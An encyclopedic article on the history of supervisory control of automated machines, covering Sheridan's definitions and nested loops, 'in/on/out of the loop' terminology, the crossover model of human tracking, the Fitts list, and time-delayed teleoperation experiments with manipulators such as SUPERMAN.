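# Supervisory control: what research on operators of automated systems found about attention and intervention, and how it relates to "in the loop" and "on the loop"

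## What it means to supervise an automated system

In supervisory control, a person directs a machine through a computer, which handles the moment-to-moment control. The person sets goals, watches what happens and steps in from time to time. Pilots work this way when the autopilot is on, and so do operators in the control rooms of power stations and chemical plants. Engineers began to study it in the 1960s, with mechanical arms that a person operated across a long signal delay. Psychologists joined them because many of the difficulties turned out to concern what people notice and when they act.

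Much of the vocabulary comes from Thomas B. Sheridan (born 1929), an American engineer. He wrote his doctoral thesis on the dynamics of human operators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1959, and stayed there for most of his career as a professor of mechanical engineering and later also of applied psychology.

### The control loop

A control loop is a cycle of measurement, comparison and correction. In the usual example, someone sets a household thermostat to 20 degrees. A sensor measures the air at 18, and the thermostat compares the two figures and switches the boiler on. Once the room has warmed to 20, the thermostat switches the boiler off. Engineers call this loop closed because the effect of each correction shows up in the next measurement. A heater on a timer is open loop because it runs for an hour whatever the room's temperature.

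A house's heating can be controlled in three ways. In manual control, a person sits beside a thermometer and opens and shuts the valve by hand. If they fall asleep, the temperature drifts. In supervisory control, the thermostat makes the corrections. The person sets it to 20 degrees, glances at the display now and then, turns it down before a holiday and shuts the boiler off if something smells wrong. In full automation, nobody does any of these tasks. For example, an installer might set a frost-protection circuit to 5 degrees, seal it and leave, and the same setting would then apply every winter.

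Under supervisory control, an automated system can keep working while its supervisor isn't paying attention, as a thermostat keeps a room warm while the person who set it sleeps. This makes the arrangement attractive, but it also causes much of the trouble with it, because a system that is working well is no evidence that anyone is watching it.

### Definitions

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) first defines supervisory control as everything a human supervisor does when interacting, by way of a computer, with a complex and semiautomatic process. It then gives a strict and a broad version of the definition. The report, published by the US National Research Council, came out of a two-day workshop that Sheridan chaired in Sarasota, Florida, in February 1983. Nine specialists discussed how to run experiments on supervisory control and what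 designers needed from researchers.

When Sheridan and Hennessy summarised general usage of the term "supervisory control", they gave a strict sense first. In this sense, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through sensors, effectors (motors, valves and other devices that act on the world) and the surroundings. An undersea vehicle that measures and corrects its own depth fits this description. In the broad sense, the computer need not close a loop. It only has to condense a mass of data into an integrated display, or expand a short command into detailed actions, even if it gets no immediate feedback on the results. A mechanical arm that runs through a stored series of movements without checking whether it has grasped anything is under supervisory control only in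 the broad sense.

The distinction may seem less important to the supervisor than it is to an engineer. The supervisor sees and acts only through the computer and so, as the two editors pointed out, may not know whether the computer is checking its own results.

The word "supervisory" comes from an analogy with a manager and staff. The manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. The more capable the staff, the less the manager needs to be involved. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a book chapter, gives a simpler version, in which the operator works through "a talented assistant". Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, a review of the field's history, reduced Sheridan's model to a person controlling a physical process through an intermediary computer.

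An older definition comes from work on undersea machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways for people to control submersible vehicles and their manipulators from a distance, and introduced a ten-level scale of automation. Their definition from those years describes a hierarchy. At the lower level, a device with sensors, actuators and a computer can make decisions and control itself for short periods under restricted conditions. At the upper level, a person monitors the device remotely and intermittently operates it directly or reprograms it.

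This definition is narrower than the strict definition of 1984 because it places the person at a distance from the machine and sets explicit limits on the machine's independence. It also includes direct operation as part of the job, so a supervisor who resumes manual control for a minute is still exercising supervisory control. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) gives a shorter definition that mentions neither distance nor limits. In it, a person interprets what is happening with the aid of a computer and gives subgoals to a computer, which then works towards them automatically.

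None of these definitions requires a sophisticated machine. The simplest case Sheridan and Hennessy could find was a lift operator who sees a passenger hurrying up and presses the "door open" button. This overrides a few relays that are closing the door automatically.

Two other fields use the term "supervisory control." In industry, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems gather readings from scattered equipment, such as pipelines and waterworks, and send commands to it. In mathematics, the supervisory control theory that Peter Ramadge and Walter Wonham published in 1987 is a method for deriving an automatic "supervisor." This supervisor is a formal object, not a person, and it keeps a system of discrete events within a specification by blocking some of those events.

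### Two nested loops

Sheridan drew supervisory control as one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the computer measures the process, compares the measurement with its instructions, and corrects the process. In the outer loop, the person reads a display, compares it with what they want, and changes the computer's instructions. In an airliner, for example, the autopilot senses deviations from the selected altitude and moves the control surfaces many times a second, while the pilot may change the selected altitude a few times an hour.

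He then divided the computer into a "human-interactive" one near the supervisor, which accepts commands in terms a person can use and presents the results, and a "task-interactive" one at the machine, which runs the fast control loop. The two are often separated by a long distance, a signal delay or a channel too narrow to carry everything. This has little effect on the fast loop, because that loop runs entirely on the machine's side, but the supervisor must wait longer to give the next instruction and to learn whether the last one worked.

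This structure did not appear all at once. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, an essay whose history runs from 1940 to 1985, traced six stages:

1. A person works on the task with their own hands.
2. The person works through displays and controls.
3. Computers improve the displays and carry out commands open loop.
4. The computer answers questions, runs simulations and closes the loop through its own sensors, at least for short periods.
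5. Distance separates the computer that serves the person from the computer that serves the task.
6. One person supervises several processes, each with its own task-interactive computer.

Stage three already meets the broad definition of supervisory control, and stage four meets the strict one. Stage six follows easily from the division of the computer, because one supervisor's station can serve many machines in turn.

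Sheridan and Hennessy observed that the levels of a system with nested loops are loosely coupled, so what happens at one level is hidden from the others. This is efficient while all is well, because the supervisor need not follow every valve, but during a failure it can make the system's state very hard to work out. They thought that a supervisor could not be aware of every event at once in any case, and might not be able to weigh all the relevant facts even with access to them. They therefore wanted designers to meet a demanding standard. The system should show only what a decision requires, in the most understandable form, alert the supervisor to conditions such as failures, and suggest courses of action or lay out the likely results of each.

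### The five functions

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Sheridan and Hennessy wrote "instruct" where he often wrote "teach"; both words mean giving the computer its orders. Aviation was one of the fields to which he applied the idea, in a 1983 report for NASA, *Automation, supervisory control and workload in flight management*. A routine flight on autopilot involves all five functions.

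Before departure, the crew plan the flight. They choose the route, cruising altitude, fuel load and an alternate airport, and in doing so decide what to leave to the automation and when to stop relying on it. They then teach the automation by entering the route into the flight computer, point by point, and selecting the altitude and speed for the autopilot to hold. Once the autopilot is flying, they monitor it. They compare the aircraft's position with the plan, check the fuel against the forecast, and may reduce the selected speed a little in rough air. Sheridan and Hennessy counted such small adjustments as part of monitoring, although in a wider sense any act that changes, stops or replaces what the automation is doing is an intervention.

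If a thunderstorm lies across the route, the crew can intervene by selecting a new heading, which the autopilot will fly. If the autopilot begins an unexpected descent, a pilot can disconnect it and fly by hand. This kind of intervention, in which the person resumes manual control, is called a takeover. After landing, the crew can learn from the flight. If they found that the computer started the descent too late for the wind that day, they will plan the next flight differently.

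The functions also run at different speeds. Monitoring and small adjustments feed back on each other at very short intervals. A longer cycle links intervention to new instructions. After diverting round the storm, for example, the crew must tell the computer how to rejoin the route. The longest cycle leads from learning back to planning and may take days. Sheridan and Hennessy called these the inner, intermediate and outer loops. All three are cycles in the supervisor's own behaviour, so this "inner loop" is not the fast loop that the autopilot closes.

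Sheridan's undated short essay *Automation* lists six functions rather than five, with diagnosis of problems as a separate step between monitoring and intervention. The addition is useful because a pilot can see that the aircraft is descending and still not know why, and the right response depends on the reason.

The supervisor shares the work with the automation. In the nuclear power plants of the early 1980s, electronics triggered the emergency safeguards, such as high-pressure coolant injection, when conditions became extreme. The human supervisor took the follow-up actions and handled less threatening failures alone. Sheridan and Hennessy reported a then common belief that people were far better than any computer at finding the best course in nonroutine circumstances. Part of the reason they gave was that nobody could write down the system's equations, or the criteria for success, for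 such circumstances. That reason becomes weaker wherever designers learn to specify more. Sheridan went further, claiming that automation will never replace people and that some combination of the two does better than either alone.

The work left to the operator is intermittent and relies more on thinking than on hand-eye coordination. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* describes monitoring as the primary task because the operator has to estimate the system's state before deciding whether to intervene.

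### In, on and out of the loop

A person is "in the loop" if an automated system cannot take an action without that person's input or approval. A person is "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while the person monitors it and can intervene. "Out of the loop" can mean that the designers gave no person a part in the action, or that a person who does have a part has lost track of what the system is doing.

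"In the loop" and "on the loop" do not correspond exactly to the loops in Sheridan's diagram. A pilot watching the autopilot is on the loop in current usage, but in the diagram the same pilot is outside the fast loop and inside the slow one. A person can also be in the loop for one action and on it for the next, for instance when a system needs permission to start a task but not to carry it out.

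### Three waves of research

Supervisory control came late to human factors, the discipline of fitting machines to the people who use them. Sheridan and Hennessy divided the discipline's history into three waves, a term they borrowed from Alvin Toffler. Sheridan later dated much the same sequence, but warned that such dates are always precarious.

From about 1940 to 1955, researchers concentrated on displays and controls, work that some called "knobs and dials engineering". The Second World War had put large numbers of people in charge of new machines, many of which did not fit them. Operators could not read some dials, small operators could not reach some controls, and large ones could not get into some spaces. Government laboratories measured eyesight, hearing and body size, and the results went into handbooks for designers.

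Between 1955 and 1970, researchers shifted from analysing the person and the machine separately to studying the whole control loop, because the two continuously affect each other. They described both with the mathematics of control and communication.

The computer brought the third wave, which Sheridan dated from 1970. A machine could now control a process automatically, combine many readings into one display and advise the operator. The members of the 1983 workshop wrote that designers knew how to build systems of the two older kinds but were "neophytes" at building systems in which a person oversees a process that a computer controls. Government and industry were adopting the technology, but the workshop's members could not yet say which strategies supervisors used, how best to divide the work between person and computer, or how errors arose between the two.

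## 1940s to 1963: the operator as a part of the control loop

Before computers could close fast control loops, a person often had to. During the Second World War, that person might be a gunner turning a powered gun to follow an aircraft or a pilot holding a heading in rough air. Engineers already had equations for the machines in these loops and wanted equations for the person too.

A pre-war report by W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan called a mathematical study of piloted flight almost impossible, because a pilot who moves to a different aircraft changes technique, perhaps without noticing. McRuer and Krendel quoted the report in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (1974), a survey for NATO's aerospace research group. They thought the bigger obstacle had been the lack of a theory of feedback, which only matured in the early 1940s.

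### A person as a transfer function

A transfer function is a rule that gives a device's output from its input. An amplifier multiplies its input by a fixed number, called the gain. An integrator adds up its input over time, as a bath collects water from a tap. A delay outputs its input unchanged after a set time. Engineers can combine the transfer functions of all the devices in a loop to work out whether the loop will settle or oscillate.

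Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer in England, studied how a man aimed a power-driven gun. He hoped that the man's movements would be roughly a linear function of the aiming error, so that the existing theory of self-correcting machines would cover them. To allow for an imperfect fit, he divided the response into a "describing function", which was the part a linear rule could account for, and a "remnant", which was everything else. Groups at the MIT Radiation Laboratory and at Aberdeen Proving Ground in the United States worked on gun tracking independently of him. Sheridan credited Tustin's 1944 paper and a 1947 work by James, Nichols and Phillips as the first publications to model an operator with the equations used for machines.

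In the standard experiment, a display showed only the error, the gap between where the machine was and where it should have been. A random-looking signal kept creating new error, and the operator moved a stick to bring the error back to zero. The experimenters could change how the simulated machine responded to the stick and compare the operator's movements with the error on the display. McRuer and Krendel published recordings from experiments like this, most from one professional instructor pilot.

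| What the stick controlled | What the operator did with the error | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's position | Added it up over time | 0.18 s (a less trained subject) |
| The machine's speed | Multiplied it by a constant | 0.14 s |
| The machine's acceleration | Responded to how fast it was changing | 0.43 s |
| The speed of a machine that drifted away if left alone | Multiplied it by a constant | 0.07 s |

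The operator's transfer function therefore depended on the machine, much as Crowley and Skan had feared.

### The operator as a simple amplifier

*A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems* (1954), by Birmingham and Taylor of the US Naval Research Laboratory, started from this adaptability and treated it as both a help and a problem for designers. A designer could count on the operator to get the most out of any control system, however poor. But an equation for a person's behaviour in one loop would be wrong for the same person in another, and if a design worked only because the operator compensated for its faults, those faults might go unnoticed.

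They proposed simplifying the operator's task, because the evidence suggested that people responded more precisely and less variably when they had less to do. The best performance would therefore come from a system whose mechanical parts did the difficult mathematics and left the person to act as a simple amplifier, moving the control in proportion to the error. One way to achieve this was "unburdening", or relieving the operator of part of the task.

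The pilot's recordings support the view that more complex machines are harder to control. When the stick controlled speed, the pilot only had to amplify, and the delay was 0.14 seconds. When it controlled acceleration, the pilot also had to anticipate, and the delay tripled. These readings come from one person, but McRuer and Krendel also wrote that adapting to a difficult machine adds to the operator's workload, takes more concentration and leaves less capacity for the unexpected. A simple machine doesn't always make the task simple, however. In the recording of the less trained subject, the stick directly set the machine's position, and the operator had to integrate.

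Birmingham and Taylor limited their evidence to "short periods of activity", so it doesn't show how well someone would keep up even an easy task over a long watch. They also didn't treat the operator's place in the loop as permanent. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, a history and critique of the "loop" phrases, read them as arguing that engineers should replace people with mechanical components wherever feasible. On this reading, if safety required a person to monitor the machine anyway, that person could also do a component's job, provided they did it more efficiently.

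### The crossover model

An equation for the operator of one machine did not carry over to the next, so Duane McRuer, an American control engineer, and his colleagues wrote an equation for the operator and machine together. People adjust to whatever they are controlling, so the combination changes much less than either part. In the recordings above, the less trained subject supplied integration when the machine lacked it, and the pilot supplied anticipation when the machine was sluggish. For most of the machines, the combined equation had the same form: a gain, an integrator and a delay.

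This is the crossover model. In McRuer and Krendel's notation, with $Y_p$ for the person and $Y_c$ for the controlled machine,

$$Y_p Y_c = \frac{\omega_c\, e^{-j\omega\tau}}{j\omega}$$

Here $\omega$ is the frequency of the signal, $\tau$ is the effective delay, dividing by $j\omega$ represents integration, and $\omega_c$ is the crossover frequency, which also sets the gain. Below the crossover frequency, the person and machine together amplify the error signal, so feedback can largely correct the error. Above it, they weaken the signal, and feedback has little effect.

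Suppose the delay is 0.2 seconds and the crossover frequency is 4 radians per second, so one full cycle of the error takes about 1.6 seconds. The integrator makes the response lag by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. The delay adds 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees. The total lag is 136 degrees, which is 44 degrees short of 180, so the phase margin is 44 degrees.

At a lag of 180 degrees, every correction would arrive half a cycle late, after the error had swung to the other side, and would push it further that way. At the crossover frequency, each push is as large as the swing that caused it, so the oscillation would never die out. With a margin of 44 degrees, the system overshoots a little and swings back, but each swing is smaller than the last.

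An operator can easily lose that margin. If the delay doubles to 0.4 seconds and nothing else changes, the swings grow instead of shrinking. (Delays in later remote manipulators were measured in seconds.) An operator who tries harder, making larger corrections for the same error, also reduces the margin by raising the crossover frequency. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the system becomes unstable when that frequency reaches about 7.9 radians per second.

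The operator can correct more gently, but then the machine follows less closely. By McRuer and Krendel's rule of thumb for slow signals, the mean squared error, as a share of the mean squared input, is about a third of the squared ratio of the input's bandwidth to the crossover frequency. For an input containing frequencies up to 1 radian per second, that share is about 2 percent at a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second and about 8 percent at 2.

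Engineers still use this kind of analysis. In the 2013 review by Hancock and colleagues, Richard Jagacinski described how designers deal with aircraft that tend to oscillate under a pilot's control. They may make the controls less sensitive (which lowers the gain in the equation above), reduce lags (which lowers the delay) or filter the pilot's movements.

The single-loop model applies to practised operators who give one task their full attention, with a machine whose behaviour stays constant. It does not describe what happens when they look away. Even in a tracking task, people do not always respond smoothly. *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller* (Gaines, 1969) presents evidence of nonlinear and discontinuous behaviour as well as the successes of the linear models.

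### The Fitts list

A few years before Birmingham and Taylor wrote about how difficult an operator's task should be, ten psychologists considered which tasks to give people at all. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), was a research plan for the US Air Navigation Development Board. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited it, and its comparison of people and machines became known as the Fitts list.

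The psychologists concluded that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from particular cases to general principles, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, doing calculations and other deductive reasoning, and doing many things at once. Some of these conclusions rested on measurements, such as a flight experiment in which disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft by instruments. The psychologists described others as little better than informed opinion, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do later.

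The group also described four possible futures for air traffic control: full automation, automation with a human monitor, semi-automatic control with people performing certain critical functions, and human control with better displays and computers. They had serious doubts about the human monitor, because people with little to do for long periods become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. An alarm might wake a controller when the equipment failed, but the controller would not understand the traffic at that moment and just before it, and so could not make sensible decisions.

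Fitts and colleagues therefore advised engineers to consider having machines monitor people instead. Equipment could, for example, prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. They also wanted human tasks to be active and interesting, because activity helps people stay alert and keep their skills. This is consistent with Birmingham and Taylor, because someone acting as a simple amplifier has an easy job but must do it continuously.

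Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected readers to question its advice on monitoring and wrote in the foreword that research could settle the matter. Fitts and his colleagues called the advice a hypothesis that needed testing in places such as power plants and military lookout posts. They acknowledged that people already monitored electrical substations and might, in special cases, be more dependable monitors than machines.

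The list's main weakness as a design method is that it suggests a single, permanent division of labour between person and machine. Hancock and colleagues described how researchers moved on to adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between the two as demands change. In 2013 Peter Hancock still considered that development controversial and unfinished.

### Dating the phrases

None of this shows when people began to say "in the loop". Anderson and Fort became interested in the question while working on AI ethics with technology developers, who used the "loop" phrases rather indiscriminately. They searched by hand for many combinations of the words, mainly in the Internet Archive, because it holds older material and documents that never appeared in journals, and secondarily in Google Scholar.

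The first clear printed use of "human in the loop" that Anderson and Fort found was in a 1958 progress report from the Naval Research Laboratory, in an item on target tracking by Birmingham and others. A 1957 conference paper came close, referring to the "tie-in of the human operator to the control loop" of an airborne navigation computer. Anderson and Fort think engineers may have used the phrase, or something like it, in conversation since the mid-1940s, partly because a 1948 textbook mentions "components in the loop". The textbook shows that the vocabulary was available, but not that anyone applied it to people.

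Their earliest source for "out of the loop" is a 1963 paper by Joseph Shea, a manager of the Apollo programme. Shea listed "man out of the loop" among several catchphrases already in use, so the expression must be older than his paper. He connected it with the question of which tasks suited people and which suited machines, a comparison Fitts and colleagues had also made. He suggested that the argument was often about semantics, and he preferred the phrase "man optimized in the system".

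Each phrase existed by these dates but may be older, since a search of digitised text can easily miss an earlier memo or a poorly scanned report. The evidence for the original meaning is stronger, because it comes from the surrounding engineering work as well as the phrase itself. Anderson and Fort found that the person "in the loop" was at first a control-system component that engineers wanted to simplify and, where possible, replace. Monitoring for safety appeared in the same literature, but Birmingham and Taylor treated it as a separate role.

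This early usage came from both control engineering and the military, since the engineers were working on weapons for a naval laboratory. It predates research on supervisory control. A gunner in the loop in 1958 was moving the gun, whereas the phrase would now imply that the gunner was approving an action proposed by a machine. The phrase was not yet paired with "on the loop", which Anderson and Fort did not find in print before 2000.

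## 1963 to 1982: time delay and the first supervisory control experiments

An operator on Earth controlling a mechanical arm on the Moon and watching it on television would see the arm respond about 2.6 seconds after moving the control, because both the command and the returning picture take time to travel. Hill and Bliss used this round-trip delay in trials at the Stanford Research Institute in California, described in *A Computer Assisted Teleoperator Control Station With Tactile Feedback*. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, a master's thesis at MIT, put the round trip through a relay satellite at five to six seconds.

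The crossover model shows how much trouble this causes. Adding the Moon's 2.6 seconds to the operator's own 0.2 gives a delay of 2.8 seconds. The integrator already uses up half of the 180 degrees of lag that the loop can tolerate, which leaves 90 degrees, or π/2 radians, for the delay:

$$\omega_c < \frac{\pi/2}{2.8} \approx 0.56 \text{ radians per second}$$

At that limit, one full swing of the error takes about 11 seconds. To keep the earlier example's 44-degree margin, the operator would have to stay near 0.29 radians per second, or one swing every 22 seconds. Without the Moon's delay, the operator could keep the same margin at 4 radians per second.

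However, the model describes someone correcting an error that keeps changing. A block on a table stays where it is, so the operator can stop the arm and wait for the picture to catch up, which only makes the task take longer.

### Move and wait

In 1963, Sheridan and his MIT colleague William Ferrell published a study of remote manipulation with a delay, and Ferrell published further experiments in 1965. Ferrell used a "minimal manipulator", a hand that could move in two directions and grip, and that copied the position of the operator's control. The tasks were simple but needed considerable accuracy.

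Ferrell's operators made an open-loop move, stopped, waited for the length of the delay to see the result, and then made the next move. Black reported that the operators followed this "move and wait" strategy so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take. He needed only the length of the delay, the time the task took without a delay, and the number of open-loop moves it required. Written as an equation, the prediction is roughly

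$$T \approx T_0 + N\tau$$

where $T_0$ is the time without a delay, $N$ is the number of moves that end in a wait, and $\tau$ is the delay.

For example, a task might take 6 seconds without a delay and require eight moves. On the Moon it would take 6 + 8 × 2.6 = 26.8 seconds. With a delay of 5.5 seconds through a relay satellite, it would take 50 seconds. These figures are slightly too low, because Black found that each wait added a little more time than the delay itself.

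Ferrell found that the number of waits rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio of the distance moved to the permitted error at the end, so each halving of the permitted error added about the same number of waits. Black pointed out that this ratio is hard to work out for complex tasks, where counting the waits is easier.

Ferrell's hand was much simpler than a working manipulator, so Black repeated the test with an arm that had six degrees of freedom, enough to place an object anywhere within reach and turn it to any angle. It was a master-slave manipulator, in which the operator moves one arm (the master) and a second arm (the slave) copies it. Two video recorders delayed the camera's picture by 3.5 seconds. The first recorded the picture on a tape moving at 7.5 inches per second, and the second played it back 26.25 inches further along the tape's path.

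Three students each practised for four and a half hours, then stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate with a hole in it over a peg. Each task had an easier and a harder version, and the students did both with and without the delay, for a total of 360 trials. Black hung drapes around them and played noise through their earphones so that they could not see the arm directly or hear it move.

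All three students moved and waited, although Black had not suggested it and none of them knew of the earlier research. At first their moves were too large, but they improved with practice. The average completion time rose almost linearly with the average number of waits, as it had in Ferrell's experiment. Tasks took about ten times as long with the delay as without it. Black called the factor of ten a coincidence, since a different delay would have produced a different factor.

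The delay impaired the final positioning of objects most. A television picture gives little sense of depth, so without the delay the students moved the object back and forth around the target until it looked right. With the delay they could not do this, and they often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it. Waiting was also physically difficult, because the students had to hold the master arm still for 3.5 seconds at a time and even breathing could move it. Black recommended a brake to hold it during each wait.

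Black had switched off the arm's force feedback, which lets an operator feel what the slave arm is pressing against, so students sometimes pressed the slave arm's hand hard against the table without noticing. They then wasted several moves and waits before they found out why it was stuck. Turning the feedback back on could have made the arm unstable. Ferrell had shown in 1966 that this can happen when there is a delay, because the force pushes the operator's hand in response to a movement the operator made seconds earlier.

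### Letting the remote machine finish a subtask

By this equation, the operator in the example above would save 3 seconds by moving twice as fast, but 15.6 seconds if the same eight moves needed only two waits. In 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed reducing the number of waits by giving the remote machine enough sensing and local control to complete a subtask, such as grasping a block, by itself. The operator would then wait once for the whole subtask instead of once for every small movement.

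Several speakers at a series of seminars in 1964 had already mentioned a need for some form of supervisory control of manipulators, according to *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, another MIT master's thesis (McCandlish, 1966). Sheridan had suggested the topic, and the thesis tested the remedy before the 1967 proposal appeared. The US Air Force issued a report with the same title a year after the thesis (McCandlish, 1967).

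McCandlish simulated the whole task on a computer. The screen showed a block, a pair of fingers and a hole in the ground. The operator used two knobs to set the speed of the fingers, and had to pick up the block and put it in the hole. The computer could delay the operator's commands by a chosen time. It also had three automatic subroutines, which used simulated touch and load sensors to grasp and lift the block, find the hole, and lower and release the block. The operator decided when to start each subroutine and could switch it off.

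Before testing the subroutines, McCandlish checked whether Ferrell's findings held when a control set the hand's speed instead of its position. People again moved and waited. One subject needed 91 seconds without a delay, 127 with a delay of 3.2 seconds, 198 with 8 seconds and 230 with 12.8 seconds. Dividing the extra time by the delay gives about 11, 13 and 11 waits, which fits the equation fairly well. For another subject, the same calculation gives 9 waits at the shortest delay and 13 at the longest. That subject also sent more commands as the delay grew, so the number of moves isn't always a fixed property of the task.

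Two of the subjects could not detect a delay of 0.27 seconds and told McCandlish they did not believe there was one.

### Fewer commands, but not always less time

McCandlish tested the subroutines with two subjects, who worked without a delay and with a 12.8-second delay. The averages below are from at least ten completed runs in each condition.

| Subject and delay | Commands, manual | Commands, all subroutines | Time, manual | Time, all subroutines |
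|---|---|---|---|---|
| D.B., none | 20.0 | 18.7 | 90.4 s | 139.5 s |
| D.B., 12.8 s | 30.3 | 20.5 | 210.2 s | 207.3 s |
| K.C., none | 22.0 | 17.1 | 90.7 s | 128.5 s |
| K.C., 12.8 s | 24.2 | 16.4 | 230.4 s | 286.1 s |

With the long delay, both subjects sent about a third fewer commands when they used the subroutines, but neither clearly saved time. D.B. finished 3 seconds sooner than in his later manual runs and 53 seconds sooner than in an earlier set. K.C. took almost a minute longer. Without a delay, the subroutines made both subjects much slower, which irritated them.

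McCandlish measured the attention the task required by counting commands. By that measure supervisory control helped, and both subjects found the task much easier with the subroutines when the delay was long. D.B. objected when he had to return to manual control. But the count doesn't include watching, and an operator who sends no commands can still be paying close attention. McCandlish noticed that operators wanted to see the block while a subroutine was running, to be sure it was doing what they had intended.

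The subjects also had to learn that the task was only partly automatic. At first they thought they only had to press switches, but they still had to judge distances and times. McCandlish concluded that supervisory control required more training than direct control. He saw some evidence in the error counts that people were more careless when they used the subroutines, but the difference was not statistically significant.

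He also tried showing subjects the screen for only 0.6 seconds in every 4.3. He concluded that this did not seem to impair their performance and suggested that several operators might share one television channel. His figures only partly support that conclusion. In the easiest condition, with no delay and a light block, the number of commands hardly changed, but the average time rose from 61 to 80 seconds.

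Hill and Bliss found a much larger benefit with a real mechanical arm. A small computer simulated a control station, a remote station and the delay between them. The operator could work at three levels, the first of which was manual control. At the second, the operator typed two characters to send a test and an action, such as "if the fingertip sensor is closed, open the jaws". At the third, the operator started a stored program of such instructions.

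The test was to unscrew a nut from a bolt and drop it into a small container about 40 centimetres away. Under manual control, the operator turned knobs to move each joint of the arm. With the computer's help, he first moved the arm to the container and to a point just behind the nut, and stored both positions. He then moved the hand to the nut and started the program. The program turned the nut and tried to pull it back to the stored point. If the hand could not get there, the nut was still attached, and the program turned it again.

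Computer assistance saved time even without a delay. With the delay, it cut the time by more than a factor of five. (Hill and Bliss gave the delay as 2.6 seconds in describing the test and as 3 seconds in the results.) The delay slowed only the manual part of the task. The automatic part took equally long with and without the delay, because the arm's own computer ran that part without waiting for the operator.

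This is weak evidence for the size of the benefit, since one person, probably Hill himself, performed each condition only twice. The difference between the tasks may explain why McCandlish saw so little improvement in speed. Unscrewing a nut means repeating the same few movements, so one program can replace many waits. McCandlish's subroutines each did a short job once, and the operator still had to steer the block between them. Hill and Bliss no longer doubted the principle. They thought work with a delay was so slow and tedious that an experiment without some form of supervisory control would not represent the state of the art.

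Even with a local program, the operator's own commands are still delayed. In Hill and Bliss's system, a new instruction stopped a running program, but only after the delay. If an arm on the Moon began to do something wrong, it would continue for at least 2.6 seconds, plus the operator's reaction time, before a command to stop reached it. Any protection that has to work faster than that must be built into the machine.

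### How SUPERMAN removed a nut

In the late 1970s Thomas Brooks built a system called SUPERMAN at MIT to study supervisory control of teleoperators, which are remotely controlled machines with sensors and actuators. It connected a computer to a master-slave arm of the kind Black had used. The arm could measure the forces on its hand. The operator could control it manually or teach the computer to do part of a task.

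Teaching combined two kinds of command. The operator pressed buttons for instructions that are easy to name, such as "grasp" or "open". For positions, which are hard to describe in words, the operator moved the arm to the right place and pressed a button to record it. The nut-removal program worked as follows:

1. Treat every recorded position as relative to the hand's position at the start.
2. Move to the nut and grip it with a set force.
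3. Turn the hand 180 degrees.
4. Pull in the direction that would take the nut off the bolt.
5. Measure the force that resists the pull. If it is above a set limit, the nut is still on the bolt, so move the hand back in, open the jaws and return to step 2. If it is below the limit, the nut is free, so end the program.

The first step let one program remove any similar nut, in any position or orientation. The operator only had to place the hand on the nut and press a button. The fifth step makes this supervisory control in the strict sense.

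A second program put the nut in a box, using fixed positions because the box was always in the same place. It moved the hand over the edge of the box, stopped above the centre, opened the jaws and moved away. The operator could join the two programs and save them under one button. After dropping the nut, the slave arm returned to the position of the operator's handle and computer control ended.

The operator could interrupt a program by pressing a stop button, which froze the arm until they told it to continue or put the system on standby, or by pulling on the manual control, which started a takeover at once. The slave arm had been moving while the master arm stood still, so the two no longer matched. The software therefore needed a separate takeover stage to remove this mismatch before the operator could return to standby or let the program continue.

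In current terms, the operator was in the loop when starting the program and on the loop while it ran. Brooks and Sheridan wanted it to be clear when control passed between the person and the computer.

### Supervisory control against manual control

Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, used the system to compare supervisory control with four kinds of manual control. In the simplest, the operator used switches to move the arm at a fixed rate. In the second, the operator varied the rate with a joystick. The third was master-slave control, in which the arm copied the position of the operator's control, and the fourth added force feedback.

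They chose six tasks:

- Fetch a tool from a rack.
- Return the tool to the rack.
- Remove a nut.
- Sort 13 samples into two buckets by size.
- Open or close a valve.
- Fill a bucket with soil, using a shovel.

How much the computer did depended on the task. It could fetch or return the tool when the operator pressed a button. To sort the samples, the operator moved the hand over each one and signalled to the computer, which picked it up and took it to the correct bucket. In the digging task, the operator chose where and when to dig, and the computer scooped up the soil and emptied the shovel.

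The operators watched the scene on television, with either one or two views. Because the computer always took the same time over some tasks or parts of tasks, Brooks and Sheridan were able to reduce the planned 1,120 runs to 680. They divided the time for each supervised task into the time the person needed to position the arm and start the program, and the time the computer needed to carry it out. They also counted errors, such as collisions, dropped tools and tools that the hand had not gripped properly.

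Supervisory control improved performance compared with switches, the joystick and master-slave control without force feedback. Operators were slightly faster using master-slave control with force feedback than using supervisory control, but they made more errors. Among the manual modes, as one would expect, tasks took longer when the controls were less like natural arm movements. The ratios between the modes were roughly the same for trained and untrained people.

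Errors generally increased from master-slave control to the rate controls, but in some tasks people made far fewer errors with switches than with the joystick. Brooks and Sheridan thought one reason was that switches demanded so much thought that people took more care, while with a joystick they only had to push. Brooks and Sheridan also noted that in some tasks, such as turning a nut, a single switch happened to match the movement needed.

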